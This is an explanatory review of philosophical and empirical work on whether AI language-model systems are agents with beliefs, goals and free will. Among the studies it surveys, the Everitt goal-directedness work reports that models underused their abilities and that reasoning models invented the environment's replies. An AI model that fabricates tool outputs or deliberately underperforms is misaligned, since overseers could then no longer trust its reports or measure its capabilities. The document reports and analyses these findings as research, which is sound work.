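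Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that language models may change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of a prompt. He says that a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and to the extent that it adapts robustly, in many environments, to achieve coherent goals. He regards these conditions as essentially equivalent, but a system can meet the first without the second. For example, it can be useful to say that lightning "wants" the best way to ground, although lightning pursues nothing in other environments. Robust adaptation is the better guide for language models, because their fluent text makes it useful to talk about their beliefs even when their behaviour is erratic.

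Another doubt is that a model whose only input is text cannot understand what the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the challenge of symbol grounding and try to refute it, along with other sceptical challenges. They still conclude that the data does not settle whether models act in the ways that beliefs and desires require.

### How hard models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models use the abilities they have. They think that measures such as MEG don't separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. Their own score compares a model's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

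GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result).

A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose random stacking would produce a 15 cm tower on average, and a model capable of building a 17 cm tower builds one of 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

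In one task, a model had three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings had random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its error. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured the blocks in the full task as carefully as it measured the single block. In other tasks, the models had to arrange the blocks in two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program replaced one action in five with a random one and interrupted them with excerpts from Wikipedia.

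The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. No model appeared fully goal-directed on the tallest-tower task or on a task that combined measuring, planning and building, although the shortfalls for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they might be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, higher than any block could be.

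An agent-level explanation for why the model did not take more measurements is that it believed they would help but did not care enough about the towers. The behavior also fits a critic's explanation that people who write about stacking blocks seldom describe measuring the same block ten times, so a program that imitates their writing will not do so either.

Other results suggest that the models differ in some stable way. They ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and mostly in the same order on a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse. We would expect this if the prompts changed how much the model wanted to succeed, but we would also expect it from an imitator of human writing, because people who have just read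 that their work is pointless tend to do it carelessly.

Like MEG, the score can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't compare the model with a mechanism that has no goals. It also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, in which case a low score could reflect a competing goal. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so their results are a poor guide to more recent agents.

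### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should look inside AI systems for attitudes such as beliefs and goals, as well as concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude also matters because a system that believes lenders often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

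Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a particular queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Such a log would explain the system at the agent level, using evidence from inside it. Chalmers says there is no broad and reliable method for producing these logs yet, and he expects the work to take decades.

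He also helps explain what makes an internal state represent something, which List's definition left open. Many theories combine two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, and according to the use principle, it represents what it leads the system to act on. The component of the delivery machine that registered a closed bridge and rerouted the vans would satisfy both.

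Early studies often showed only that a network contained information. In 2023, for example, Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units in language models that encoded places and dates. Researchers commonly look for such information with a probe, a small program trained to recover a fact from a network's internal activity. But correlations between internal activity and facts are easy to find, and a network may contain information that it never uses.

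Chalmers describes two older experiments that also provide evidence of use. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from the network's activity. When they changed the activity for a square from "black tile" to "white tile", the network made moves that suited the altered board. Meng and colleagues (2022) located where a language model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers can edit this part of a model to put the tower in Rome, and the edited model then generates advice to fly to Rome to see it.

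An edit to Block's lookup table would change only one reply, so these networks are more like believers than the table is. But the edited belief was patchy. When researchers prompted the model with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could easily complete that sentence.

### An agent in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs and plans in an agent built on OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent received a text picture of a square grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids.

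The researchers then rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes did not significantly affect the agent's performance. Since a rotated grid is a very different string of characters, this counts against the idea that the model relied on superficial patterns in the text. When the grid had a locked door, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

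The agent was less sensible about keys that opened nothing. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two paths were equally good and a useless key lay on one of them, it took the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Here, text statistics explain something that the assigned goal does not. Saying that the agent had a slight desire for keys would only redescribe the result unless it predicted something further, such as how far the agent would detour for one.

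To find out what the agent "believed", the researchers trained a probe on the model's activity just before it began to reason about its next move. The probe identified the contents of squares with about 70% accuracy, and 75.7% at best. The resulting map was imprecise, but its positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. We explain people's mistakes in the same way when we say that a driver took a wrong turn because she believed the road was open.

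One reason for caution is that the agent has only four possible moves, so even an inaccurate map would make some mistakes look correct by chance. Also, if the agent acts on its beliefs, an accurate record of those beliefs should predict its moves better than the real grid does. But averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of its moves were correct on the real grid and only 82.5% on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues reply that they had reduced a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, although allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

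The researchers also found traces of plans. From the activity before reasoning, a decoder correctly predicted all of the next five moves in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. From the activity after reasoning, it predicted the next move more accurately (66.5% instead of 41.5%) but was slightly worse at predicting five or more moves in a row.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers also replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the places where they had decoded the map, had no effect on the agent's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the move. Changing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it does little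 to show that the decoded map guides the agent. There is good evidence that the model contains information about where it is and where it is going, but Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established that this information causes its moves.

### Playing a part

Another rival explanation is that a chatbot's replies look like those of someone with beliefs and goals because the model is playing a character. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* describes a model as playing a part in a dialogue, perhaps a helpful assistant or a witty companion, and refining the part as the conversation goes on. On this view, when a chatbot says it wants to help, the model may have no goals of its own and may just be continuing a helpful character's lines.

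This rival explanation still uses beliefs and desires, because to predict what the character will say next, we have to work out what such a character would believe and want. The dispute is therefore about who has the goals, as it was for a printed novel, where only the author's beliefs and desires are real.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post, points out that a language model responds to a user's own words, whereas a character in a novel, such as Frodo, cannot take up a reader's ideas. A model with tools can also book a real flight while playing a travel agent, and someone's credit card is charged whether or not the model was acting.

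Researchers could investigate whether a goal belongs to the model or to the character it is playing by changing the character. If a model works hard when playing a diligent assistant and badly when playing a lazy clerk, the effort seems to belong to the character. A tendency that persists across every character is a better candidate for a goal of the model's own. The attraction to keys may be such a tendency, because nobody had asked the model to play a key collector, but the researchers did not test whether it persisted with different characters. Even a persistent tendency might be only a habit, so researchers would also have to see whether the model found new ways to satisfy it when the usual ones were blocked.

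*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the characters themselves are real. It compares a conversation with a chatbot to a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which several people imagine a character together. It rejects the idea that the user is only playing a game of pretence alone, and the idea that a model with a mind is helping to simulate a character without one. On this view, the characters are real patterns because we have to attribute mental states to them to predict the conversation efficiently. That may be enough for agency on the constitutive reading. On the indicative reading, it is a reason to look for states in the underlying system that function as the character's beliefs and desires.

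### Which thing would be the agent

List says that free will would belong to the whole AI system that a computer implements, not to the computer as a physical device. He compares this to attributing free will to a person rather than to a brain. For a chatbot, though, "the whole system" could mean several things:

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, which serve many conversations at once | It can play characters with conflicting goals |
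| Physical instance | The model running on particular hardware | Several machines may handle one conversation |
| Virtual instance | The model running for one conversation, wherever the hardware is | The service may switch models partway through |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances that take over the conversation from one another | It may be spread over different machines and models |
| Character | The personality that the user meets | It can change during a conversation or appear in many |

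Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours the thread. He calls the things we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether they have beliefs and desires in the full sense. Machines in New York, Texas and California may produce successive replies in one conversation. The philosopher Birch concludes from this kind of arrangement that we are under an illusion when we think we are talking to something that persists. Chalmers replies that an online shopping cart also depends on computers in many places, yet a customer's goods are still in it when she returns, whichever computer responds.

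*Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends the virtual instance against both Birch and Chalmers, even when the service switches models during the conversation. On its view, the switch replaces one agent with another that has read the same messages, whereas on Chalmers's view the same agent continues with a different model.

The explanatory test can help because different interventions affect different candidates. If a user says that her sister is allergic to nuts, this should affect later recipes in her conversation but not in anyone else's. That belief, if it is one, belongs to the thread or the virtual instance. If engineers edit the weights to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the change can affect every conversation, so this belief belongs to the model. If the user asks the chatbot to speak as a pirate, its apparent goals may change while the information about the sister remains. So there may be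 no single thing that has all the beliefs and goals that a good explanation of the conversation requires. That makes the chatbot a less clear case of an agent than a person, whose memories, general knowledge and goals all belong to one individual.

A system can also have a quasi-desire without passing List's test. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, could also count as having a quasi-desire to learn more about the person typing. Chalmers intends his terms to be permissive, and he is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature and aims at a different one. List would exclude both ELIZA and the thermostat because simple mechanical rules explain their behavior just as well.

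A chatbot could be an agent while it is running even if it does nothing until someone types a message, though some people disagree. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He adds that a military drone could watch a coastline for months and respond to threats that nobody had specified.

### Alternatives and causal control

If a system passes the test, List counts it as an intentional agent. To have free will, it must also have alternative possibilities, and its intentional states must be the difference-making causes of its actions. List thinks that agent-level explanations presuppose real options, so he holds that any system that passes the test has alternative possibilities. Critics of his account of alternative possibilities would object to this step for AI systems, as they do for people.

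List's alternatives are options that an agent can weigh, such as two ways of repairing a faulty program. He allows that an agent may choose among them quite predictably because it has good reasons. The program that runs a language model often picks at random among several likely tokens. This gives the model different possible outputs, just as a die has six, but it doesn't by itself give the model options that it can weigh.

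Causal control is harder to establish, because it requires finding out whether the system's representations and goals explain its actions better than its algorithmic details do. The Othello network is encouraging, because changing its representation of the board changed its moves in the appropriate way. The grid-world agent's decoded map did not pass a similar test. Even in the Othello experiment, the researchers changed only something like a belief, not a goal.

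Martela (2025) nevertheless argues that some agents built on language models already have "functional free will", partly by applying List's three conditions. List finds this argument broadly consistent with his own approach but does not claim that any current system has free will. He also dislikes Martela's phrase because it might suggest a lesser kind of free will, whereas he thinks free will is always a matter of how a system works at the level of agency. The grid-world results come from one small model, so they don't refute Martela's argument.

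### Responsibility

In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari (2026) accept that List's conditions describe "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue goals flexibly without constant human control. But they deny that being best explained as an agent gives a system the kind of free will that makes it responsible. They fear that a developer could otherwise escape blame by saying the system made the decision.

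One account has three levels: functional autonomy, strong free will and moral responsibility. A self-driving car or a language model has at most functional autonomy, because it cannot revise its ultimate goals. Strong free will requires a system to revise those goals in light of its values, which on this account takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. Moral responsibility also requires sensitivity to norms and access to one's own reasons.

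Their worry about developers is reasonable, but List had already separated free will from responsibility. He holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, since a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought. Great apes plausibly have free will on his account, yet he does not think they are morally responsible. Showing that a system met List's three conditions for free will would therefore not excuse its developer. Even if the system were responsible, the developer might be too, just as an employer can share the blame for what an employee does.

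The claim that strong free will requires consciousness needs more support. Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari cite experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. These experiments show how people use the term, but people could be mistaken about what free will requires. Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari also object that a system's goals come from its developers, not from the system itself. List would reply that people do not choose everything that shaped their values either, and that nobody would have free will if it required them to.

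Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, denies that today's language models can be agents. Sarma holds that an agent must treat some boundaries as absolute and stop when it is about to cross one. Developers commonly train a model by having people rank its answers, turning the rankings into a single score and adjusting the model to score higher. Sarma argues that because truth, politeness and safety all contribute to that score, such a model can only trade them off against each other.

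This argument moves too quickly from how a model is trained to what the trained model is like. Ward notes that an agent trained with rewards may not adopt the reward as its own goal. Training for a high score could in principle produce a model that refuses certain requests whatever it might gain, and researchers would have to examine the model to find out whether it had. Sarma's standard is also much higher than List's. A mouse that runs away from a cat and towards some cheese acts on its beliefs and desires, even if it recognises no absolute boundaries. If the argument works, it counts more against language models being morally responsible than against their being intentional agents.

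### Intent in law

Courts do not have to wait for philosophers to decide whether an AI system has intentions. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of someone's inner states. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent.

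The same approach works for contracts that software makes. American statutes recognise "electronic agents" that can form a contract without a human reviewing it, and the decision to use the software for this purpose supplies the intent. Gervais and Nay therefore want courts to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then to attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind it. They do not think this requires the system to be conscious or to become a legal person.

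A fictionalist about agency could accept all of this. If a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund, a court may have good reasons to hold the shop to the promise whether or not the chatbot intended anything. So a ruling that a system acted intentionally is not evidence that the system passes the test, and the owner of a system that fails the test can still be liable.

### Consciousness and welfare

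Passing the test would not show that an AI system is conscious, because List's definition of agency does not include consciousness. He thinks an entity could in principle act on beliefs and desires without experiencing anything, or have experiences without making choices. Inferring consciousness from agency therefore requires a further premise connecting the two.

Besides agency, Ward's conditions for personhood include understanding the mental states of others and several kinds of self-awareness, including the ability to reflect on one's own goals and change them. He found the evidence about language models inconclusive, and knew of no study that had tested whether they could reflect on themselves in this way.

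Whether an AI system has welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, is another separate question. Suppose the agent in the grid really wants to reach the goal square and gets stuck behind a wall. Some theories of welfare hold that a frustrated desire is bad for whoever has it, so the agent is already slightly worse off, while others hold that nothing can be bad for a thing that feels nothing. Both kinds of theory are compatible with the same explanation of why the agent kept moving towards the wall.
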